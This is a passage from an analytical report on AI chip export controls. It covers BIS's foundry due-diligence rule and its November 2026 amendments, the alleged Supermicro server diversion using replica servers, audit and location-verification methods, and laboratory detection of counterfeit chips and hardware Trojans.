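Cedar can measure a die but can't easily tell how densely the process packs transistors, so it still needs that figure from Birch. If Willow added a die from a second foundry, Cedar would need that foundry's figure too. BIS expects foundries and packaging companies to share this information.

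Packaging is normally the last stage at which a company handles the separate dies. Afterwards they are under a lid or inside moulded plastic. A laboratory could open the package or image the dies through it, but a server maker or customs official would usually have only the model number and the seller's specification.

If Birch made the dies and shipped them to Willow, none of the routes based on a transistor count would apply yet, because nobody would have packaged the dies. The House Select Committee's account of the Huawei case concerns exports of unpackaged dies. Under the 2025 rule, Sophgo's own description of the chip would not have been enough to overcome the presumption. Sophgo could not have become an approved designer either, because BIS excludes companies headquartered in China.

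Cedar's declaration could be accurate even if some of the dies went elsewhere. Suppose Birch makes 10,000 dies and Cedar reports 6,000 packages with one die in each. Some of the missing 4,000 may have been faulty, but Willow may also have sent good dies to an unapproved company that puts two in each package. Comparing Birch's deliveries with Cedar's output and scrap records would be a simple way to find out.

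Willow could also keep the dies in separate packages and connect many of them on a circuit board. Each package would have 27 billion transistors and would pass. The dies would exchange data more slowly than inside one package, so this is a worse way to build an AI accelerator, but it would still have some use. BIS argues that a package below the limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for a single package, but the transistor count doesn't show how many packages a customer will buy or connect.

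The approved packaging companies have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the designers whose chips they measure. BIS chose the first 24 by reviewing public and government information about each, and it can ask for a site visit before approving later applicants. A large packaging company has a good reason to be honest, since it could lose its place on the list and much of its business if it made a false declaration, while a designer that exists only to place one order has much less to lose.

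The presumption mostly affects chips going from a foundry to a designer or packaging company. It does not apply to items that BIS classifies as computers, so other controls cover diverted servers.

### Doubts about whether the rule was in force

The foundry rule depended on a second measure from January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the two as working together. Presuming that a chip is restricted has little effect if restricted chips can be exported to its destination without a licence.

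In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement did not cancel the foundry rule, but it left foundries unsure what they still had to do. A letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July argued that the decision had inadvertently weakened the foundry rule by removing the licence requirement it depended on. In August, the chair of the House Select Committee asked BIS to clarify whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Tom's Hardware confused the two rules, reporting that the administration had declined to enforce the foundry rule itself.

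BIS extended the deadline for authorised designers in April 2026, so it evidently still considered the foundry rule to be in force. But the extension does not show that officials were checking declarations.

Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies were a related worry. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, pointed out in a brief (FDD 2026) that the guidance did not mention any duty on chip producers to check that their orders were not going to such subsidiaries.

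A subsidiary in Malaysia might be unable to buy NVIDIA's accelerators but still design its own and have a foundry make them. In June, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the US administration to close this gap (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). They warned that controls companies can avoid by placing foundry orders "offer no meaningful protection" (quoted in the Miami Herald).

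### What changed in November 2026

BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, before the agency had considered public comments. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt in these five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

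BIS writes that its amendments for foundries "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. It wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

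According to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), these designers can no longer use a transistor count from a foundry or an approved packaging company if they or their ultimate parents are in one of the five countries. The same applies to China, Russia and the other countries in three groups that BIS already treats as security risks. These designers can now use only the route for approved and authorised designers.

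For a designer with neither status, the effect is as follows:

| Designer | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | A low enough count could overcome the presumption | The designer must obtain approval, or the exporter must follow the rules for AI chips |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | A low enough count could overcome the presumption | The same, but BIS's 2025 criteria exclude it from approval |
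| Chilean company with no foreign parent | A low enough count could overcome the presumption | No change |

Suppose the Malaysian company designs a 100-square-millimetre chip for security cameras. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, it has 9 billion transistors, less than a third of the limit. Even if Birch packaged the chip itself and was certain of the count, the presumption would remain.

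ETNews describes the purpose as stopping Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia, splitting AI chip designs into parts below the limit, and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. A correct count for each package would not expose that scheme. Checking who owns the designer might, although a Chinese investor hiding behind a company in Chile could still rely on the count. BIS therefore also expects foundries to investigate whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

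ETNews reports that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the count-based routes, and that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, and they may lose orders from Southeast Asian designers even though nobody has accused them of giving a false count.

The rule also covers data centres, because a Chinese company that can't buy AI chips may be able to rent them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of NVIDIA's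 H100 accelerators. Linked data centres count as one, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

The exporter will mostly rely on what the data centre's operator declares about its customers, and the operator has to find out who owns those customers.

Morrison Foerster expect major effects across many industries and say companies had not anticipated some of the changes. They say some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements are contestable. They suggest that companies comment on the computing threshold and on how BIS combines linked sites, and advise foundries and packaging companies to review their customer checks and contracts. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

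## The Supermicro case and checks on where servers went

In the criminal case against three people linked to Supermicro, a US server maker, prosecutors claim that servers went to China without the licence that US export rules require. They don't claim that the servers contained the wrong parts. The case still matters for component rules because the people checking the servers relied on purchase papers, serial number labels and site visits, and buyers use the same kinds of evidence to check parts.

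### The charges and the state of the case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and was senior vice president of business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them and then sent them on to China.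 At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* reports that new US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May and that Liaw had urged a Company-1 executive to hurry.

These are allegations, and Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. The court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence.

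Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea supports the prosecutors' account of his own conduct, but no jury has yet heard the evidence against Liaw. Chang remains at large.

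On 8 December, prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment that adds a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen whom they describe as a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide this.

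Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In a letter from its chief executive, Supermicro (2026) called itself a victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and the federal authorities. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged diversion. The announcement gave few details of the findings.

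### Four checks and the inferences behind them

The servers allegedly got past three sets of company checks before a US government officer came to look for them. In each case, the checker examined something that could be true even if the servers were in China:

| Check | What the checker examined | What the checker inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's declarations | Purchase orders and statements about the end user | Company-1 would keep the servers and use them |
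| Compliance holds | The growth in orders, and leases for data centre space | Company-1 had room for what it was buying |
| Company audits | Labelled machines in warehouses, partly through photos and videos | The servers Supermicro had delivered were still there |
| Government visit | Labelled machines in a warehouse, and the answers of the people present | The same |

An end-use declaration is a buyer's statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. An exporter can usually put some trust in it because its interests differ from the buyer's. The buyer wants the goods, but the exporter could be prosecuted if they end up in the wrong country, so it has a reason to ask questions. Prosecutors say this check failed because Liaw, Chang and Company-1's executives prepared the false documents together. Supermicro's compliance staff then received papers on which the buyer and their own sales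 managers agreed.

Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. Its alleged purchases over the whole scheme came to about 25 times that amount. Supermicro's compliance team responded to the growing orders by holding shipments and starting audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space.

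Compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments to a major customer, but they apparently lacked the authority to keep them stopped when a co-founder objected. An outside observer told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme, which seems a little harsh given that staff had stopped the shipments.

The auditor could also have checked the leases against outside evidence. An AI server with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 of them would need about 20 megawatts, before counting cooling. A landlord or electricity supplier could have confirmed by phone whether Company-1 had a site with that much power. The auditor would not have needed to inspect a server, but would have had to find the phone number independently instead of taking it from the lease.

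Supermicro's compliance team began an audit in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor on Supermicro's staff to carry it out and worked with Company-1 to manage access. For a more rigorous audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replica servers with serial number labels. The Justice Department says the scheme used thousands of replicas overall, while Gerut describes hundreds at this audit.

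Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that one of the auditors was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and that Sun supplied photos and videos of the machines instead. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. That may have been an accurate count of labelled machines, but it didn't establish that any of them was a server.

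The auditors also needed a total to compare their count with. If each server cost $400,000, 2,107 servers would be worth about $840 million, or a third of what Company-1 allegedly bought. The auditors may have been looking for only some of the deliveries. But an auditor who found every unit on a list would still need to ask who wrote the list and where the rest of the customer's purchases were.

In a separate review in 2024, a Supermicro board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the controls (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The court records suggest that the alleged scheme was already under way by then. It isn't clear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, and if none did, the review could not have caught the scheme.

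In December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas. Sun met the officer under a false name, claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and made false statements about the servers.

Supermicro's letter implies that the replicas deceived the officer, but the Justice Department describes their use only as an attempt to pass the inspection. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and prosecutors filed the indictment three months later, so the officer may not have been fully convinced.

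A second inspection is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. If both inspectors read labels in a warehouse that the buyer controls, one set of replica servers can fool them both. Component checks have the same weakness. If a buyer reads the maker's name on a chip and an auditor later reads the same name, the auditor has not independently confirmed who made the chip.

### How an inspector could recognise a real server

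Switching a machine on would have exposed a non-working replica within minutes, but a warehouse may not have enough power to do so. A single eight-GPU server needs several times the power an ordinary office socket supplies, and a liquid-cooled rack can't safely run without its cooling system. The auditor would have to bring equipment or move a few machines to a data centre, and an honest customer might object to having sealed boxes opened. A more careful fraudster could also put a cheap working computer inside the case and program it to display the right serial number.

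Device attestation, in which the GPU proves its identity with a key built into the chip, would detect that cheaper computer. The auditor would send a challenge and compare the GPU's identity with the factory's record for that server, if the record includes it. Because each GPU has its own key, the auditor would also notice if Company-1 moved a few real servers between warehouses and presented them repeatedly.

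This only works if the auditor knows which machine is answering. A replica connected to a network could pass the challenge to a real server in Shanghai and return the server's reply. The auditor would therefore have to unplug the network cables and connect directly to the machine, using software from a trusted source.

Nobody would have to test all 2,107 units. Suppose a tenth of them were replicas and the auditor picked 30 at random. The chance of finding at least one replica would be

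1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

At an hour each, 30 tests would take one person about four working days. A sample this small would be nearly useless for finding the rare, well-hidden alterations that the SL5 draft addresses. But diverting servers is profitable only in bulk, so a dishonest buyer has many missing machines to account for. If most of the machines were replicas, as prosecutors allege, one or two tests would probably have been enough to find one.

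The calculation depends on the auditor making the selection. If Company-1 chose the 30 machines, it could keep 30 real ones to show the auditor. The auditor should pick serial numbers from Supermicro's shipping records and ask to see those units, without revealing the selection in advance. In a full warehouse this may mean moving a lot of pallets, and if the customer says a machine is at another site, the auditor has to be willing to go there.

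Unannounced visits would have left less time to prepare. They require a right of access in the sales contract, and a US officer working abroad generally also needs the host government's cooperation. Data centres have good reasons to refuse unannounced visitors, especially centres that hold other customers' machines. A workable compromise might be to agree on a week for the visit and name the site on the morning of the visit. Even a surprise visit would achieve little if the replicas were permanently in place and the visitor only read their labels.

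All of these tests can fail if the auditor would rather not find anything. An auditor on the seller's staff may depend on managers who want the sale, and one from an outside firm may want to be hired again. Supermicro could reduce this pressure by having auditors report to the independent directors, barring auditors from accepting customers' hospitality, and sending two people who don't usually work together. It could also let only the compliance team lift a hold. Its directors recommended improvements to the compliance programme in August. The board adopted them all, but the company's announcement does not describe them.

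The expense of an audit does not justify weaker checks on sales of this size. Even if a thorough audit cost $100,000, that would be 0.004% of $2.5 billion. Lost sales are the larger cost, since a customer who dislikes the audit can buy from a competitor that asks fewer questions. The company that supplies all of these competitors therefore has an important role.

### NVIDIA's checks on server makers

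NVIDIA sells GPUs to Supermicro, Dell and the other server makers, so it can put pressure on all of them at once. After the November 2026 export rule took effect, NVIDIA told partners including Dell and Supermicro to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

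In early December, NVIDIA extended its checks to Taiwan, where many of these servers are built. It reportedly asked assemblers including Compal and Asus to pause shipments, and required another review even for orders it had already approved (徐, 2026, *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨！仁寶、華碩入列 連已批准訂單也得重審* ["NVIDIA reportedly sends urgent order for Taiwanese makers to pause shipments"]). NVIDIA disclosed in a securities filing that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products involving Taiwan (Pritchard, 2026, *Nvidia Says It Is Re-Evaluating Some Taiwan Shipments of Controlled Chips*). Asus said its deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said its operations were normal (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations*). The reported pause may therefore have affected only some orders.

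Other investigations had given NVIDIA reasons to look again. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from NVIDIA and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reported that in late November Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, was looking into reports that one of its NVIDIA racks was in a Shanghai data centre. The data centre had links to Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. Taiwan was also working with the United States to investigate shipments through third countries and was considering wider export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*.

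A second review by NVIDIA could catch a false order that a server maker's sales staff had helped to approve. NVIDIA can also notice when the same customer, address or director appears in orders to several server makers, which no single server maker can see. But NVIDIA also earns money from these sales, and it is a step further from the final buyer. If it reviews the same purchase papers and leases, it may repeat the server maker's mistake. Finding a particular rack in Shanghai is more useful, because investigators could use its serial numbers to trace it through shipping records to the customer who was supposed to have it.

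### Chips that report their location

Inspectors can confirm where a server is when they visit, but the buyer could ship it elsewhere afterward. Some US lawmakers therefore want a way to verify where AI chips are after delivery. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring this for export-controlled chips. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't be.

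One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so if a computer at a known location receives the reply after t seconds, the chip's distance from it is at most

d = 300,000 × t / 2 kilometres.

If a computer in Singapore sends a GPU a random number and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the GPU must be within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even over a perfect connection. Relaying the message through another machine would add to the delay. The GPU's signature prevents a nearby computer from answering in its place, unless someone has extracted the key.

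The method is much better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at proving that it has been moved. A slow network or an indirect route can make a GPU in Singapore appear to be thousands of kilometres away. The time the GPU takes to sign is also part of the measured delay, so an extra 20 milliseconds adds 3,000 kilometres to the maximum distance. The operator would need reference computers close to the data centres, and chips that sign quickly or in a predictable time.

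A diverted GPU could also stay offline and never respond, as could a legitimate one in an isolated facility such as the SL5 draft's Red Zones. A missing response would give the authorities a reason to visit, but they wouldn't know where to look if the server had left the site. A stricter design would make chips stop working unless they regularly confirmed their location. Smugglers would find that harder to ignore, but a fault in the system, or an attacker who gained control of it, could shut down thousands of honest customers' machines.

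In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against building kill switches and backdoors into its chips, saying they would give hackers a way in. A location check requires neither, since a chip can answer a challenge without accepting commands. NVIDIA later announced monitoring software that could help customers keep track of their GPUs, but made it optional. A company planning to send its servers to China presumably would not install it, though a customer worried about theft might.

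There is also a commercial objection, which is that foreign customers may not want a US company or agency to know where their computers are and could turn to suppliers that don't ask. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Limiting the reply to a country or broad region would reveal less about each customer, but it would also be less useful to an inspector looking for a particular warehouse.

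Even an exact location would not show who is using the chip, since a GPU could stay in Malaysia and pass every check while a Chinese company rented it over the internet.

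## What laboratory inspection finds that documents miss

In the Supermicro case, auditors allegedly counted serial number labels on machines that didn't work. Counterfeiters similarly print a false maker, model or date on the casing of individual chips. A laboratory can often detect this by examining what is under the markings.

The two most useful public studies are several years old. In 2012, US government investigators reported on laboratory tests of parts they had bought from online sellers. In 2023, a team led from Bochum, Germany, searched four chips for deliberate changes. Later research has improved the Bochum method, but published methods are still far from being able to check a current AI accelerator.

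### Test purchases by an invented company

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, invented a company with a fictitious owner, staff and website. GAO applied on the company's behalf to join three internet platforms where brokers sell military-grade electronics. One platform accepted the company without all the documents it had requested, another accepted it based on made-up business references, and the third rejected it. None of the platforms contacted the references.

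GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes 16 purchases in three categories:

| What GAO ordered | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real part numbers for rare or discontinued parts | 7 | All 7 were suspect counterfeit |
| Real part numbers with a date code later than the end of production | 5 | All 5 were suspect counterfeit |
| Part numbers that did not exist | 4 | Sellers supplied all 4 |

"Suspect counterfeit" is the strongest term the laboratory uses. GAO didn't send the laboratory the last four purchases because no genuine parts existed to compare them with. The sellers had apparently shipped whatever parts they had. Forty sellers offered to supply the non-existent parts, and one also offered a part whose number GAO had invented.

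The laboratory found parts that had been sanded and re-marked, and used parts sold as new. It opened two memory chips from one purchase and found another company's silicon inside. Memory chips of this type are used in at least 41 US weapons systems.

GAO chose among the lowest-priced sellers, who all turned out to be in China, and it warns that the results can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. The results have little relevance to a server maker that buys memory directly from the manufacturer, but more to one that turns to a broker because the manufacturer has stopped making a part or has run out.

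A buyer could have caught many of these frauds without a laboratory by phoning the manufacturers before ordering. The manufacturers confirmed that they had stopped making the parts before the dates on them, and that the invented part numbers had never existed. That information would have been enough to reject at least nine of the 16 purchases.

GAO does not report what paperwork came with the parts it bought, so its purchases show that sellers put false markings on parts but not how often they also supplied false certificates.

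The purchases were part of a wider Senate inquiry into military supply chains. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), investigators found 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. They traced 100 of these cases through the supply chain, and 70% of the parts in them led to China. The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that China was the dominant source. The true number of cases was probably higher, since the committee criticised the Defense Department and its contractors for failing to detect or report counterfeits.

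### Certificates of conformance and brokers

A certificate of conformance is a supplier declaration that comes with a delivery and states that the parts match the order. It usually gives the part number, the quantity and a lot number or date code. If Dogwood, the imaginary memory maker, ships chips directly to Hazel, its certificate is good evidence, because Dogwood made the chips and has the production records. An authorised distributor buys from Dogwood under contract, so a certificate it passes on is almost as reliable.

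Independent brokers buy surplus stock from factories and from each other. Suppose Dogwood sells 5,000 chips to a factory, which uses 4,000 and sells the remaining 1,000 to a broker with a copy of the certificate. The broker adds 4,000 counterfeits and sells Hazel 5,000 chips with that copy. The certificate is genuine and the quantity matches, but four chips in five are fake. If Hazel asks Dogwood, Dogwood will truthfully confirm that it issued the certificate. To uncover the fraud, Hazel would have to find the factory and ask how many chips it had left to sell.

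The broker may also sign its own certificate. An honest broker who bought from another broker can only repeat what that seller said, so after several sales Hazel may have several certificates that all rest on one unsupported statement. Suing over a false certificate may also be difficult. In GAO's test, two sellers with different company names gave the same name and contact details for payment. This might have an innocent explanation, but one person could have been behind both.

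Careful buyers therefore prefer manufacturers and authorised distributors, and test what they have to buy elsewhere.

A later criminal case shows that counterfeiters may fake the paperwork as well as the goods. The Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) describes how Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, imported tens of thousands of fake Cisco network devices from China and Hong Kong. Most were older, cheaper Cisco products, some of which earlier owners had thrown away. Counterfeiters had modified them to look like expensive new models and added false labels, boxes and documentation. Aksoy's companies took in more than $100 million, and the devices reached hospitals, schools and classified military systems.

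US customs seized about 180 shipments on their way to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022. Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop, and he answered at least two by having his lawyer provide forged documents. Customers kept buying from Aksoy for years while officials and Cisco had good reason to suspect him.

The counterfeiters often added components that bypassed Cisco's checks on software licences and hardware authenticity. A device that started up normally and reported the right model could therefore have deceived a buyer. Because many of the devices really were Cisco products underneath, an inspector would have needed to compare them with the correct model part by part.

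### How a laboratory inspects a suspect part

SAE AS6171, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sets out test methods for suspected counterfeits. The higher the risk, the more tests it calls for. Laboratories generally begin with tests that leave the part usable and open the package last. The table gives the main steps, with the number of GAO's 12 tested purchases that failed each one:

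| Test | What it can reveal | Does the part survive? | Failed in GAO's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, reused pins, poor or mismatched markings | Yes | 12 of 12 |
| Wiping with solvents | A false surface or new printing | Yes, but it may lose its markings | 4 of 6 |
| X-ray imaging | The wrong size of die, or different wiring inside similar parts | Usually | 3 of 12 |
| X-ray fluorescence | The wrong metals in the pins or plating | Yes | 6 of 12 |
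| Electron microscopy of the surface | Fine traces of sanding | Usually | 10 of 12 |
| Electrical test | The wrong function, speed or power use | Usually | Not among the tests reported |
| Opening the package | The maker's name, part number and date on the die | No | 9 of 12 |

Visual inspection, the simplest test, caught every counterfeit. This is encouraging for buyers with small budgets, but it also suggests that these counterfeiters made little effort. Measuring the package and checking whether the pins would take solder each caught only one purchase, because a used or relabelled chip usually has the right shape and still solders well.

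X-ray fluorescence detected no lead in the metal of the pins in six purchases, although US military specifications required at least 3%. Inspectors also use the technique to check consumer electronics for excess lead.

An electrical test is most useful if it covers all of the part's functions at the temperatures and speeds the maker specifies. A slower version of the same chip may pass a quick test at room temperature and then fail in a hot server. Used parts can also pass, since they may work perfectly until they wear out early.

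Opening the package gives the most direct evidence of who made a chip. It could reveal a CXMT memory chip in a case marked with another maker's name, which an inspector who read only the outside would miss. If one company designs a chip and another fabricates it, the markings on the die may identify only the designer. The laboratory then has to study how the chip was built to identify the fabricator, and even that won't show where the chip was packaged or who owns the factory.

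The laboratory also needs to open several units from each delivery. In GAO's purchases, chips with the same date and lot number often had different dies inside. A counterfeiter who collects old chips from many sources and prints the same label on all of them produces this kind of mixture, perhaps with a few correct chips in it.

### Comparing a chip with its design file

These tests can show that a chip is mislabeled. They are much less useful if the chip comes from the right factory but someone has secretly changed its circuits. Researchers call such a change a hardware Trojan.

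In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether an inspector could find such changes by photographing a chip and comparing it with its design file. The team had four chips and their design files because Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos created the same kind of mismatch by altering the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. His colleagues then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

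Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation or store a value. Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions, adding some cells and replacing others. In total, he changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells. The search went as follows:

1. The inspectors removed silicon from the back of the chip by milling and chemical etching, until they could see the layer containing the cells.
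2. They took thousands of images of this layer with an electron microscope and joined them into one picture.
3. They lined up the picture with the design file, correcting for small distortions.
4. Software compared each cell with what the file said should be there, and flagged those that looked wrong.

The results varied with the chip's manufacturing generation, where a smaller number of nanometres (nm) means smaller features:

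| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, which one person could review in about nine hours at a minute each. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, and Ruhr University Bochum notes that a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. All three missed changes were on that chip, and each replaced one working cell with another.

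In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with better software and found every planted change. They also found that some cells with different functions look identical in such images. Moos had placed his changes at random, so an attacker who knew which cells look alike could be harder to catch than his results suggest. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips identify these cells in advance and avoid them.

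The method needs a trustworthy design file. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original design was clean and that any tampering would happen during manufacturing or transport. A backdoor in the design would appear in both the chip and the file, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. A cloud company also doesn't have the design files for the accelerators it buys, so it would depend on NVIDIA or AMD to provide them or to make the comparison. Few designers would hand over such valuable files.

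The inspection also destroys the chip. But if someone altered the design on its way to the factory, an inspector could find the change by destroying only one or two chips. A foundry prints many copies of a chip from the same set of masks, or stencils, so the change would be in every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this kind of check, with international inspectors confirming that a few randomly chosen chips match the intended design. If the factory made a separate set of masks for one customer, the inspectors would have to take their samples from that customer's chips.

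### How far published methods are from AI accelerators

Current AI accelerators have much smaller features than any of the Bochum chips, and their transistors, called FinFETs, have raised fins instead of a flat surface. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that published work on chip imaging mostly covers generations from 180 to 28 nm. Only four papers dealt with FinFET chips, and none with the newer type of transistor that manufacturers are now introducing.

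Size is another obstacle. The area that Puschner and colleagues photographed on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre and took 36 hours. At the same speed, the 600-square-millimetre die in the transistor-count example would take

600 / 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 22,500 hours,

or more than two and a half years with one microscope. Several microscopes or faster ones would shorten this, but the smaller features would need more detailed images. False alarms would also multiply. The 28 nm chip produced about one for every 4,000 cells, so a chip with a billion cells would produce roughly 245,000 at the same rate.

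Governments and specialised companies may be well ahead of the published research. Karadağ and colleagues note that the equipment can cost millions of dollars and is used in practice mainly for national security and supply chain assurance. The laboratory that found TSMC's die inside a Huawei accelerator could clearly examine an advanced chip, but recognising who made a die takes far less detail than checking every cell in it.

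X-rays could in principle show the circuits without destroying them. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial laboratory X-ray scanners at about 300 nm to 1 micrometre, and describes an experimental laboratory instrument that can image features of 160 nm. Both are too coarse to show the transistors in an AI accelerator. The finest X-ray images come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nm on part of a commercial chip in 2024. The researchers first had to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres across, and a 600-square-millimetre die would yield about 24 million squares 5 micrometres wide.

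The same group had earlier imaged part of a 16 nm chip without cutting out a piece, at a resolution of about 19 nm. Anthony Levi, one of the physicists involved, said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that with a few upgrades there was "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. But a year later, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi, wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods were still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are working on speeding up the imaging.

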